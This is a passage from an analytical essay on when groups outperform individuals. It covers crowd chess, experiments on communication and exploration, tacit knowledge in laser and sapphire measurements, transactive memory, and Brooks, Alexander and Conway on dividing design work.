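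The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) reports that mentors advised the team, so it did not rely on amateurs' votes alone. It also reports that Carlsen got a small advantage but could not exploit it. The game used a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so neither side could rely much on memorised openings.

The group only drew with Carlsen, and it had far more time in total. If each of the 143,000 people spent ten minutes on the whole game, they used nearly 24,000 person-hours. Carlsen could have spent at most about 800 hours, even without sleeping. Chess programs that can beat any human player were also freely available in 2025. If many voters or forum members consulted one, the draw would be weak evidence of how well people think together.

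Other such matches show no clear advantage for larger groups. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people the year before. Carlsen drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat one in 2014. These were single games with different rules and advisers. A better test would have teams of two, three or four players of known strength play many games against individuals, to measure how much each extra player adds.

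### Groups that found more by talking less

Communication takes time, but an experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, shows that it can do harm even when it takes almost none. They asked groups of three people to find the shortest route that visits every dot on a map and returns to the start. Anyone can see which of two routes is shorter. But the best route may look nothing like the second best, so making small improvements to a good route often leads to one that no further small change can shorten, even though a shorter route exists.

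In the procedure Stafford describes in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, each person made 17 attempts at each map, with 50 seconds per attempt. In some groups the members saw each other's latest routes after every attempt, in others they saw them after every third attempt, and in others they never saw them. They could not discuss anything.

Someone in the group found the best possible route in 44.1 per cent of trials when members never saw each other's routes, compared with 33.3 per cent when they saw them every time. The groups without contact were nominal groups, so constant contact made the real groups less likely to find the best route than the same number of people working alone.

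If all three people had the same chance of finding the best route independently, a group rate of 44.1 per cent means each person's chance was about 17.6 per cent. Two such people would find it about 32 per cent of the time. By this rough estimate, three people in constant contact were about as likely to find the best route as two people who never communicated.

Constant contact did improve the average route, because people with poor routes could copy better ones. But copying also left fewer people exploring different ideas. Stafford explains that even a poor route may contain a stretch that belongs in the best one. When everyone copies the current leader, those useful stretches disappear from the group, so the leader can no longer borrow them to improve.

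Groups with intermittent contact got most of the benefits of both constant contact and no contact. Bernstein and colleagues report that these groups found the best route frequently, like the groups without contact, and that their routes were good on average, like those of the groups in constant contact. Their routes improved most in the rounds when they saw each other's work after a period apart. The experiment also let some people save their own best route and reload it. Like constant contact, this raised the average quality of routes but reduced exploration, so people can stop exploring because of their own earlier answers as well as other people's.

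*Collective minds* describes a similar result from an experiment by Derex and Boyd. Groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds, with later discoveries building on earlier ones. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The groups that split into pairs got further. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was specific to drawing routes, although both tasks reward trying different approaches.

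Intermittent contact can slow a group down. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that slower exchange keeps a wider range of solutions in use, which can eventually lead to a better one. But in an early model of how organisations learn, slower learning also made the group take longer to agree. A team that needs an answer within an hour may do better to copy the first good one.

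### Ants and people in a maze

Separation helped because each member could work on their own route. When people have to act together, though, too little communication can be worse than too much. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, December 2024) tested this with a puzzle that looks the same at any size. Ants and people had to move a large T-shaped load through two doorways. The load fitted only after a particular series of turns, and the obvious first move was wrong.

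In the experiment Giancotti describes in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, people tried the puzzle alone, in groups that could talk, and in groups that could not speak or gesture. Those in the silent groups wore masks and glasses, and could communicate only by pulling on the load. This made them more like the ants, which mainly sense each other's efforts through the load.

Very few ants could solve the puzzle alone. Groups of about seven solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always solved it given enough attempts, though no ant understood the maze. In a computer model that reproduced their behaviour, a newly arrived ant pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds and then goes along with the load's motion. When many ants are pulling, one newcomer cannot easily change the load's direction, so the load slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. With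 a small group, the load wanders back and forth.

People, by contrast, did worse in silent groups than alone. According to Giancotti's approximate figures, 60 per cent of individuals solved the puzzle in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with 17 per cent of silent groups. The first people to pull in effect voted on the direction, and everyone else quickly joined in. Dreyer and his co-authors suggest that people pulled in the direction they expected others to choose, even if they privately preferred another. The group then tried the obvious move, which was usually wrong. Members also could not see the whole puzzle from where they stood.

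Groups that could talk succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. They often talked for tens of seconds before moving anything, which gave someone a chance to argue for a less obvious move. They did much better than silent groups, but only slightly better than a person working alone. If two randomly chosen people tried the puzzle separately, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one would succeed in fewer than 13 attempts. The talking groups were also slower than the others.

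The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* likewise reports that groups that could talk performed about as well as their average member. One explanation is that the groups let someone take charge but did not choose their most capable member. Being able to communicate more does not solve that problem unless it also helps people recognise who is right. The study's puzzle is also a poor test of dividing the work, because it had a single load that could not be split into separate tasks.

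### When more bandwidth helps

The ants needed very little bandwidth because they all followed the same simple rule. People bring different ideas to a problem, so they need to communicate more before they can act together. More bandwidth helps most when one person's next step depends on something a colleague knows, and explaining it takes less time than rediscovering it. In the formula for team size, more bandwidth reduces the hours of talk per pair, which makes larger teams worthwhile.

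Communication does more harm when people searching for an answer can see each other's attempts too soon. The harm comes from how often they look, so a fast channel need not be a problem if they use it only at intervals. In Bernstein's experiment, sharing routes after every attempt reduced exploration, but sharing them after a period of separate work helped.

The right amount of contact can therefore change within a single project. If one engineer is designing a machine and another its casing, the first should tell the second immediately if the machine gets wider. If both are also looking for a way to make the machine lighter, each should probably finish a sketch before seeing the other's.

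## Knowledge that is not put into words

An engineer can tell a colleague that her machine has become wider, because she knows the width as a number. She may find it much harder to explain why a casing looks likely to rattle. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. A person uses tacit knowledge but has not put it into words, or cannot. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of faces. Most people can pick out a friend among a thousand strangers, but few could describe the friend well enough for someone else to do it.

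In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. He argued that knowing how cannot consist only of knowing rules. A person has to apply a rule sensibly, and if that required knowing another rule, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. At some point she must be able to apply a rule without relying on another one.

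The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, makes the same point about algebra. A teacher can explain in a week how to move a term from one side of an equation to the other, but nobody spends that long teaching pupils that an *x* in chalk usually means the same as an *x* in print. Such unstated rules are endless, so no written explanation can be complete. Readers can still follow one if they already know what the writer left out.

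### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge, which differ in what it takes to pass them on. He called knowledge relational if people could state it but have not. They may be keeping it secret, think it too obvious to mention, or not realise that anyone needs it. A colleague can often get it by asking the right question.

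Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. A physicist can write down equations for how a bicycle stays up, but people learn to ride by practising, not by reading the equations.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community, and a newcomer may need years to acquire it. Someone riding a bicycle through traffic has to balance and also judge what a driver's glance means, and drivers behave differently from one city to another. Speaking a language is a similar ability. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society, with individuals drawing on it.

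All three differ from low bandwidth. A faster channel will help an engineer who knows ten relevant facts but has time to mention only three. It will not help if she cannot state the facts or doesn't realise they matter. Suppose an experiment depends on 20 details, of which three are crucial, and nobody knows which three. Instructions that include 15 of the 20 at random have only a 40 per cent chance of including all three crucial ones. A faster channel could carry all 20 only if the sender could list them.

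The two problems overlap when people can show something they cannot describe. A video call carries far more information than a letter and may let a colleague see how tightly to turn a screw.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

Collins studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between about £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at all seven laboratories, and later at the five in North America that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

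Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Of the 12 useful links he traced between laboratories, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

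One difficulty was that the people who had built working lasers did not fully understand why they worked. A scientist at Origin saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that people then considered unimportant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience, and a visitor without it could have inspected the laser closely and missed the cause.

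The information scientists did put into words could also mislead. One source laboratory gave others the equations for the curved shape of its electrodes, and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had made a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

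The British university laboratories mostly did not talk to each other, because they saw each other as competitors. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that visitors would not think to ask about important details. One scientist at Origin said that a published article always proves that its authors have done the work, but never tells readers enough to repeat it. Ordinary secrecy therefore explains part of why the knowledge failed to spread, but we cannot tell from the study how much. A team whose members all wanted the same result would have avoided most of that loss, but would still not have known about the transformer.

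The study is also weak evidence that contact is indispensable. Any laboratory that got stuck could look for someone to visit, so we don't know how many would eventually have succeeded without help. Collins accepts that a laboratory might manage with published sources. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but when scientists at an American university set out to follow it, they began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right. Contact did not guarantee success either. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

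### Measuring the quality of sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a later case in more detail, and one with less secrecy. The skill was measuring how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it in motion. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, which is higher when the vibration dies away more slowly. They wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported Q values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside the Moscow group had measured more than about 50 million.

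The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate, and watches the vibration fade. Energy leaks through the thread, its clamp and the remaining air, so a small fault in any of them makes the reading too low.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different ways of hanging it over three weeks, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back the next summer with another one, and after a week and 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result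 at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists had learned several things by watching Chekhov. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did, so the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. He spent half as long pumping out air before each trial, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He used fine silk thread where they had used steel piano wire, and greased it with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose. He also made tiny adjustments for days before he accepted a result, whereas they had been inclined to believe a reading once they had got it several times in a morning.

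Collins has now put most of this into words. The Glasgow group could have read in an earlier Russian book that a film of fat mattered, with pork fat as an example. But neither group could say how much grease was right or how much care the clamp needed. Collins concludes that the two laboratories did not have to pass on any knowledge of the deepest, communal kind, because they already shared the language of physics. Much of what they did pass on was relational knowledge, which people could state once they had noticed it.

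The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist. After a few days in Moscow they were convinced that the Russian results were real, although they had not seen a high reading themselves, and they stayed convinced through months of failure. Their trust was justified, but the same trust could keep a group working for months on a false result. A group could also succeed without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

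### The case for one head

These studies suggest an argument for the single expert that does not depend on how fast people can talk. Suppose someone making a kitchen knife has a feel for both steel and how a handle sits in the hand. As she shapes the blade, her feel for handles makes some blades seem wrong, and she drops them without saying why. If a bladesmith and a handle-maker share the job, they make a worse knife because the handle-maker can't put his feel for handles into words, so the bladesmith can't use it to choose a blade.

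The argument assumes that an expert can use her unspoken knowledge of one part while she works on another, which is plausible but not guaranteed. Cyclists keep their balance by steering slightly towards the side on which they are falling, and many experienced riders have no idea that they do this. An engineer who cycles well will not necessarily design a better front fork. She may have to build the bicycle and ride it to test it, in which case a separate test rider could do the riding for her.

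A group does not always have to put its knowledge into words. The Glasgow physicists learned by standing next to Chekhov while he worked. People can also use a colleague's judgement without learning how he reached it. For example, the handle-maker can hold a blade and say it is too heavy at the front. In Wentworth's contract example, the business owner may be unable to list everything she wants, but she can reject a clause when the lawyer shows it to her. This does not fully answer Wentworth, because the lawyer has to know which clauses to show her, just as a physicist has to think to mention the transformer.

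Asking for such judgements takes time, so how often people have to ask matters a great deal. In an invented example, an expert needs 40 hours to design a knife. Two specialists each design half of it and work twice as fast as the expert, so each needs ten hours. Some choices about one part depend on a feel for the other. The expert makes each of these choices in ten seconds, while the two specialists must each spend five minutes looking at a sample and agreeing.

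| Choices that need a feel for both parts | Expert's hours | Pair's elapsed hours | Pair's person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.1 | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| 120 | 40.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 370 | 41.0 | 40.8 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | 42.8 | 93.3 | 186.7 |

The pair uses fewer person-hours than the expert until there are about 120 such choices, and finishes sooner until there are about 370. With a thousand choices, the expert does much better on both measures.

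The expert also needs an unspoken feel for every part of the job, which she can't get by reading. The Glasgow physicists were already specialists, yet they needed about a year from their first visit to learn to make one measurement. The expert's feel may also be wrong, and if she never has to explain why she dropped a blade, nobody can point out that her reason was bad.

### Using knowledge without sharing it

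People can sometimes benefit from what others know without learning it. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which boats are about to leave half empty, and no central planner could collect all such facts while they were still true. Hayek thought that prices solve much of this problem. If someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why it has become scarce.

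Not all of this knowledge is tacit. The shipper could easily say which boats have room, but by the time he had told everyone who might care, the boats would have sailed. Prices also work for tacit knowledge, since people can buy a violin without learning how to make one.

But a price can replace an explanation only when the buyer needs to know very little. The manufacturer needs to know how scarce tin is, and one number is enough for that. A bladesmith cannot learn from a handle's price which blades will suit it. Most teams also have no prices for what their members do for each other, so Hayek's argument applies more directly to an economy than to five people designing a machine.

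In 1994, the economist Eric von Hippel called information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to the person who needs it in a form they can use. Information can be sticky because it is tacit, because there is so much of it, or because its owner charges for it. Von Hippel suggested moving the problem-solving to where the sticky information already is.

His examples included custom computer chips. The customer knows what a chip should do in her product, and the manufacturer knows how to make chips. If the manufacturer designs the whole chip, the customer has to explain a need that she may understand only after trying a few designs. Manufacturers instead put their general rules into design software and let customers design the circuits themselves. The customer can then try many versions without explaining any of them, while the knowledge of production stays with the manufacturer.

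This works because the manufacturer put the little that customers needed to know about production into software. If both sides hold sticky information relevant to the same choice, von Hippel expected the work to go back and forth between them, as in the knife example. He thought that when this became too expensive, people would try to divide the problem differently, so that each part needed sticky information from only one place.

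### Knowing who knows what

Members of a team can leave knowledge with the person who has it only if they know who that person is. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for group members' individual knowledge combined with their shared awareness of who knows what. He developed the idea from couples, in which one person may remember birthdays and the other bills.

*Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), by Liang, Moreland and Argote, tested whether people develop such a system by training together. Moreland, Argote and Ranjani Krishnan also describe the experiment in a chapter of *Theory and Research on Small Groups*. Ninety business students worked in groups of three to assemble part of a radio from a kit. They had to fit dozens of components into the right places on a circuit board and wire them together.

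Half the groups trained together. In the other half, each person trained alone and met the rest of the group only at the test. Everyone got the same instruction, with a demonstration of about 15 minutes and up to 30 minutes of practice. A week later, each group had seven minutes to write down how to assemble the radio and then up to 30 minutes to build one without notes.

Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained alone, though they were no faster. They did better even though each member had probably practiced less, since each group of three had shared one radio in training, while people who trained alone had each built their own.

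The researchers then rated videotapes of the test for three signs of transactive memory: members remembering different parts of the job, working together smoothly, and trusting what the others knew. Groups that had trained together scored higher on all three. After the researchers adjusted for these scores, the type of training no longer had a statistically significant effect on the number of mistakes. The two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how well the members liked each other or how keen they were to win a prize.

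This fits the idea that people did better because they knew who knew what, but the videotapes are not proof. The judges rated the groups while watching them build the radios, so a group may have looked smooth and trusting because it was building well. Only one of the two judges was unaware of which groups had trained together and what the researchers expected to find. People who train together may also learn general habits of teamwork that would help in any group. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and field studies have consistently found that groups with stronger transactive memory perform better.

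The experiment suggests that process loss occurs partly because strangers, however well trained, do not yet know who knows what. A team that loses a member loses some of this knowledge. Mistaken beliefs about who knows what also do harm, because people then take their questions to a colleague who cannot answer them. The experiment does not show that three people can beat an expert at building radios, because nobody in it built the test radio alone.

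### Unspoken knowledge on both sides of an interface

Tacit knowledge does little to stop people from dividing a job if only those doing one part need it. Three of the seven British laboratories in Collins's laser study mainly wanted a beam for other experiments. One British laboratory that had failed to build a laser bought one from Canada, and its scientists could then use the beam without knowing how to shape an electrode. Someone designing a gravitational-wave detector needs to know the Q of sapphire, but not how to grease a thread. The designer does have to trust the person who measured the Q, which was difficult while few Western physicists knew the Moscow group.

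Usually only one collaborator needs a given bodily skill. A surgeon relies on the anaesthetist's manual skill but does not have to learn it. Communal knowledge is often needed by everyone involved, but colleagues in the same field already have it, as the physicists in Moscow and Glasgow did. It causes more trouble when people from different professions do not notice that they use a word differently.

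Knowledge that is not put into words is a serious obstacle when people working on one part of the job need a feel for another part at every step and do not have it. Asking a colleague for a judgement a few times will not make up for this, and neither will longer instructions. In the knife example, the handle-maker might have to spend several months at the forge, or one person might have to make the whole knife.

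## Why design work is hard to divide

According to AI Impacts, the groups that Thorndike tested in 1938 did better than individuals at three of four tasks: solving crosswords, completing vocabulary items and finishing limericks. They had no advantage at making crosswords.

People solving a crossword that someone else has designed can take the clues in any order. One of them may know rivers while another knows operas, and they can judge from the crossing letters whether an answer is probably right. Designing a crossword is harder to divide, because each word limits the words that can cross it. Suppose one person chose the words across and another chose the words down, without consulting each other. If two letters match by chance about one time in 15, the letters at five crossings would all match about once in 760,000 attempts.

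Finishing a limerick also takes invention, and groups still did better at it, perhaps because the opening lines had already set the subject, the metre and a rhyme. One early experiment is limited evidence, but making a crossword is a small design task, and larger designs are hard to divide for similar reasons.

### What sets design apart

Designers discover some of the requirements only as they work, whereas people who solve a stated problem know from the start what would count as an answer. Essence of Software's *What is a design problem?* gives the example of an Apple phone whose ring/silent switch pulled people's hair. Nobody listing the requirements for a switch would have thought to rule that out, and no such list is ever complete, because a product can fail in endless ways.

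In *The Design of Design*, Brooks (2010) describes a review of the plans for a deep-sea oil platform. The maintenance foreman said one unit should be made of heavy steel, because his crew would never be able to reach it to repaint it. The engineers then redesigned everything around the unit so that people could reach it. The foreman could hardly have raised the problem before there was a layout to look at.

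Each choice also changes what the other choices should be. Philip Steadman of University College London uses the example of a clock. A spring-powered clock needs an escapement, the mechanism that releases the spring's force in regular steps, but an electric clock does not. A manager therefore cannot assign the escapement to anyone until somebody has decided how to power the clock.

Finally, people judge a design as a whole. Suppose one team writes the part of a program that stores photographs and lets users recover deleted ones. Another team writes the part that stores letters and makes deletion permanent. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but someone who learned the program on photographs will eventually lose a letter by assuming it can be recovered. Neither team could have found this problem by testing only its own part.

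### Conceptual integrity and the surgical team

This program lacks what Brooks called conceptual integrity, the quality of a design that reads as the product of one set of ideas. In *The Mythical Man-Month* he called it the most important consideration in designing a system, and recommended leaving out good features that do not fit the system's basic ideas. He contrasted most European cathedrals, where later builders changed the style to suit their own taste, with Reims, where eight generations of builders kept to the first architect's general plan.

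A designer working alone tends to settle the same small question the same way each time it comes up, without having to think about it. In a group, somebody has to notice that two people are answering the same question before the group can make their answers match. This kind of integrity does not make a design good, since a designer can apply a bad idea consistently.

Brooks concluded that a design should come from one mind, or from a very few that agree. He also knew that a few people cannot build a large system in time. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He imagined ten programmers building it, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed the team would be another seven times as productive because it was small and needed little communication. Even with these generous assumptions, they would have needed ten years, and the system might have been obsolete by the time they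 finished.

His solution came from the programmer Harlan Mills, who proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person operates and the rest support her. The "surgeon" specifies the program, designs it, writes it, tests it and drafts its documentation. A "copilot" knows all the code, discusses the design with the surgeon and could take over from her, but she doesn't have to follow the copilot's advice. The other eight members are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

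The ten people divide the labour but leave the design to the surgeon. Most of them talk mainly to her, and she settles disagreements alone. The time she spends designing limits how much faster she can finish. If a programmer working alone would spend 40 per cent of her time on design and code, helpers who took over everything else would let her finish at most two and a half times as fast. If all ten people worked full time, they would use four times as many person-hours as she would alone. Brooks cites one small trial with "phenomenally good results", which is encouraging, but the trial did not compare the team with other ways of organising the same people.

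For larger jobs, he wanted many such teams under one system architect. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, but if they are split into 20 surgical teams, only the 20 surgeons have to coordinate the design, which leaves 190 pairs. The architect specifies everything the user sees, and the teams decide how to make it work. A clock's architecture, for example, is its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned to read a wristwatch can also read the clock on a church tower, even if the mechanisms inside are different.

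Brooks had learned the value of this separation from a mistake. When IBM needed written specifications for OS/360, the manager of ten architects said they could write them in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his people could do it on time and would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the job to the programmers. They also finished three months late, their specifications were worse, and he estimated that the resulting lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

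The ten architects never wrote a competing version, so the extra year is a manager's estimate of what would have happened. He acknowledged that many factors had influenced the decision. He also blamed the system's faults on its designers' habit of adding to a second system every refinement they had left out of their first, and a single architect might have done the same.

### Where collaboration helps a design

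By 2010 Brooks had a fuller account of what groups can contribute, but he still maintained that no design task divides perfectly and few divide well. Before people can share a design, each of them has to learn its purpose and constraints. If learning takes *l* hours and designing takes *d*, one person needs *l* + *d* hours, while *n* people need at least *nl* + *d* person-hours.

Suppose a job takes one designer 40 hours, 10 of learning and 30 of designing. Five people who never need to talk could finish it in 16 hours, but they would use 80 person-hours because each of them has to do the 10 hours of learning. Their learning alone takes 50 person-hours, which is more than the single designer needs for the whole job, so they would use more person-hours than she does no matter how fast specialisation made them at designing.

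Brooks still thought that groups were better than individuals at some stages. When several people interview users, they ask different questions and notice different things left unsaid. A group can also explore more alternatives at the start of a design. When the first plan for IBM's System/360 computers proved too expensive for the smallest models, its architects split into 13 teams of one to three people, and each team sketched a new design. The two designs Brooks judged best were surprisingly alike, although the teams had not communicated, and they became the basis for the whole range.

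That competition was closer to a nominal group than to a division of labour, because every team attempted the whole design and a judge chose among the results. In an experiment at Sandia Labs that he cites, people who brainstormed alone on computers produced at least as many ideas as groups did, and their ideas were significantly more original, feasible and effective.

Brooks thought collaboration was most valuable when people review a design. For example, engineers at a submarine yard had specified a half-cylindrical tank made of about 20 pieces, and the foreman suggested rolling one cylinder, cutting it in half and covering it with a flat plate. Reviewers can work separately before they meet, and they can criticise a design they could not have produced.

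In the design teams he had seen, however, each part had one owner at a time, who worked on it alone and then brought a proposal to the others. He distrusted software meant to let everyone change a shared model together. If an admiral moves a wall in a submarine to make room for repairs, someone has to check how the move affects the space behind it, the structure, the noise, the pipes and the wiring.

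He made an exception for pairs, who can exchange ideas quickly without splitting into separate lines of thought. He cites studies of programmers in which two people working together at first produce less than two working apart, but make far fewer errors. In an invented example, two programmers working separately spend 40 per cent of their time correcting mistakes, so only 60 of every 100 hours produce lasting work. Working as a pair, they produce 15 per cent less but spend only 20 per cent of their time on corrections, which gives them the equivalent of 68 hours.

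Brooks supports his larger claim, that most great works come from one mind or two, with a list of famous names that includes Homer, Bach and Michelangelo. But people may remember only a work's most famous contributor, and Brooks acknowledges that some scholars think teams were always the norm. He also cites the most complete comparison he knew of, in which researchers in Delft filmed one designer and a team of three working on the same problem. One of the analysts found almost no difference in how the designer and the team completed their work. But a comparison of one designer with one team could easily miss a real difference.

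### Alexander's attempt to calculate the parts

The architect Christopher Alexander hoped to calculate the right way to divide a design, and he published his method in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964). *Dawning Insights in Early Christopher Alexander* (Gabriel, 2023) reconstructs how the method worked and why Alexander gave it up.

Alexander thought it was easier to say what is wrong with a house than what is right with it, so he described a design problem as a list of possible misfits, such as a kitchen that is hard to clean. Two misfits interact if correcting one can affect the other. He compared misfits to lights, which are connected if the misfits interact. Every second, a light that is on has an even chance of going off, and a light that is off has an even chance of coming on again if it is connected to one that is on. The design is finished when all the lights are off.

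How long this takes depends on the connections. Ten unconnected lights that all start on take about 4.7 seconds on average to all go off. If all ten are connected to each other, each has an even chance of being off a second later as long as any light is on. The chance that all ten are off together is therefore 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the average wait is 1,024 seconds, about 17 minutes. Two separate groups of five, with every light connected to the others in its group, take about 48 seconds on average. A designer who can find such groups and settle each one separately saves a great deal of work, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

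Alexander applied the method to rebuilding an Indian village of about 600 people. He listed 141 requirements, such as making the best use of fertile land, and about 1,400 interactions between them. A computer program was supposed to divide the requirements into groups with as few interactions as possible between groups. It split them into two groups at random, moved one requirement at a time between the two as long as this improved the split, and then divided each group the same way. His book presents four large groups containing 12 smaller ones. A designer would draw a solution for each small group and then combine the drawings.

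Gabriel tried and failed to reproduce these groups with both Alexander's methods and modern ones. Fifty of the interactions were listed in only one direction, apparently because of clerical errors, but these errors weren't the only problem. When he ran his version of the program 100 times on one of the four large groups, he got 70 different ways of dividing it, and the first split scored equally well every time. If the same requirements support so many divisions, a manager has little reason to think that any one of them is the natural way to divide the work.

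Steadman objects to an earlier step, identifying which requirements interact. A designer cannot do this without some idea of the form. In a spring-driven clock, the accuracy of the escapement may interact with the strength of the spring, but neither matters in an electric clock. Alexander wanted designers to list the interactions before they had any preconceptions about the form, so he was asking them for information they did not yet have.

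### Why a city is not a tree

Alexander himself reported another weakness in his programs, which was that the most natural groups of requirements often overlap. Gabriel found that Alexander wrote four more programs to correct the first one's faults, and that the last two no longer limited each requirement to a single group.

In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), Alexander turned this into a general criticism of planning. He calls a collection of groups a tree if, for any two of them, either they are completely separate or one is inside the other. A company chart that divides departments into offices is a tree. In a semilattice, groups can also overlap, as long as the part they share is itself a group in the collection.

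His example was a street corner in Berkeley, where a newspaper rack stood in the entrance of a drugstore. The rack belonged with the shop, but it also belonged with the traffic light, because people waiting to cross read the headlines and sometimes bought a paper. If one person designed the shop and another the crossing, the shop's designer might move the rack indoors and spoil the wait at the crossing, which she had never thought of as her responsibility.

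Alexander found the same pattern in Middlesbrough, an English town that a planner proposed to divide into 29 neighbourhoods. The areas served by its schools, clubs, post offices and grocers overlapped and did not match the neighbourhoods. He thought planners draw trees anyway because the mind cannot picture overlapping groups at once. Someone asked to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball can sort them by kind or by size, but has to switch between these groupings to picture both.

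With 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 groups of two or more, while a semilattice can contain over a million. Most of those groups would not matter to anyone, so the figure exaggerates how much a planner loses by drawing a tree. Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, accept the value of analysing cities this way but reject some of Alexander's arguments and his conclusions. Alexander admitted that he could not yet draw a plan for a semilattice city, and that the wrong overlaps between groups produce only chaos.

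People can sometimes divide a design even when its parts overlap. If the shop and the crossing share only the newspaper rack, their designers can meet about it once, or a third person can take charge of it. But if most elements belong to several groups, the designers have to consult each other about nearly everything.

### Conway's law

Designers may divide a design where their organisation is already divided. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to produce designs that copy their own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five steps and the second in three.

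The law holds because two parts can work together only if their designers agree on an interface, and people who never speak are unlikely to agree on one. So a manager who sets up teams before anyone understands the problem has already made some of the design decisions.

In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested a general form of this idea, which they call the mirroring hypothesis. They compared pairs of software products that did the same job, one built by a company whose developers worked closely together and the other by a looser community of open-source contributors. If products mirror organisations, the parts of the open-source program should depend less on one another.

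It did in every pair they examined. They measured how far a change to one component could spread to others through the connections in the code, and the two products in a pair differed by up to a factor of six. Matching products by function rules out one alternative explanation, that open-source contributors choose simpler things to build.

But MacCormack and colleagues could not assign developers to organisations at random, and the design may have shaped the organisation instead. Strangers find it hard to work on a program whose parts are tightly connected, so perhaps only programs with separable parts attract a large open-source community. In either case, dispersed groups rarely work on tightly connected designs. The test does not show which kind of organisation made the better product.

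### Online teams with fixed and changeable roles

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine studied 22 experts hired online, who worked in six teams to develop websites. Each team had a workflow, a plan that divided the project into tasks and set the order in which people would hand them on. The plans helped people coordinate, but often kept them from adapting when the work turned out differently than planned.

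Valentine, Bernstein and colleagues tried a different arrangement in *Flash Organizations* (2017), hiring online workers into temporary organisations with roles, teams and a hierarchy. As members learned more, they could propose changes to the tasks and to the organisation itself, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. These organisations completed open-ended projects, including designing a product, developing software and producing a game.

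The studies suggest that strangers can share design work if they can change how it is divided as they go. The evidence is limited because the two arrangements were used on different projects, and the people who built the system in the second study also tested it. The flash organisations also had leaders and more ways to communicate, so we cannot tell how much of their success came from the changeable roles. Neither study had a lone expert attempt the same work.

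### How thousands of people design one product

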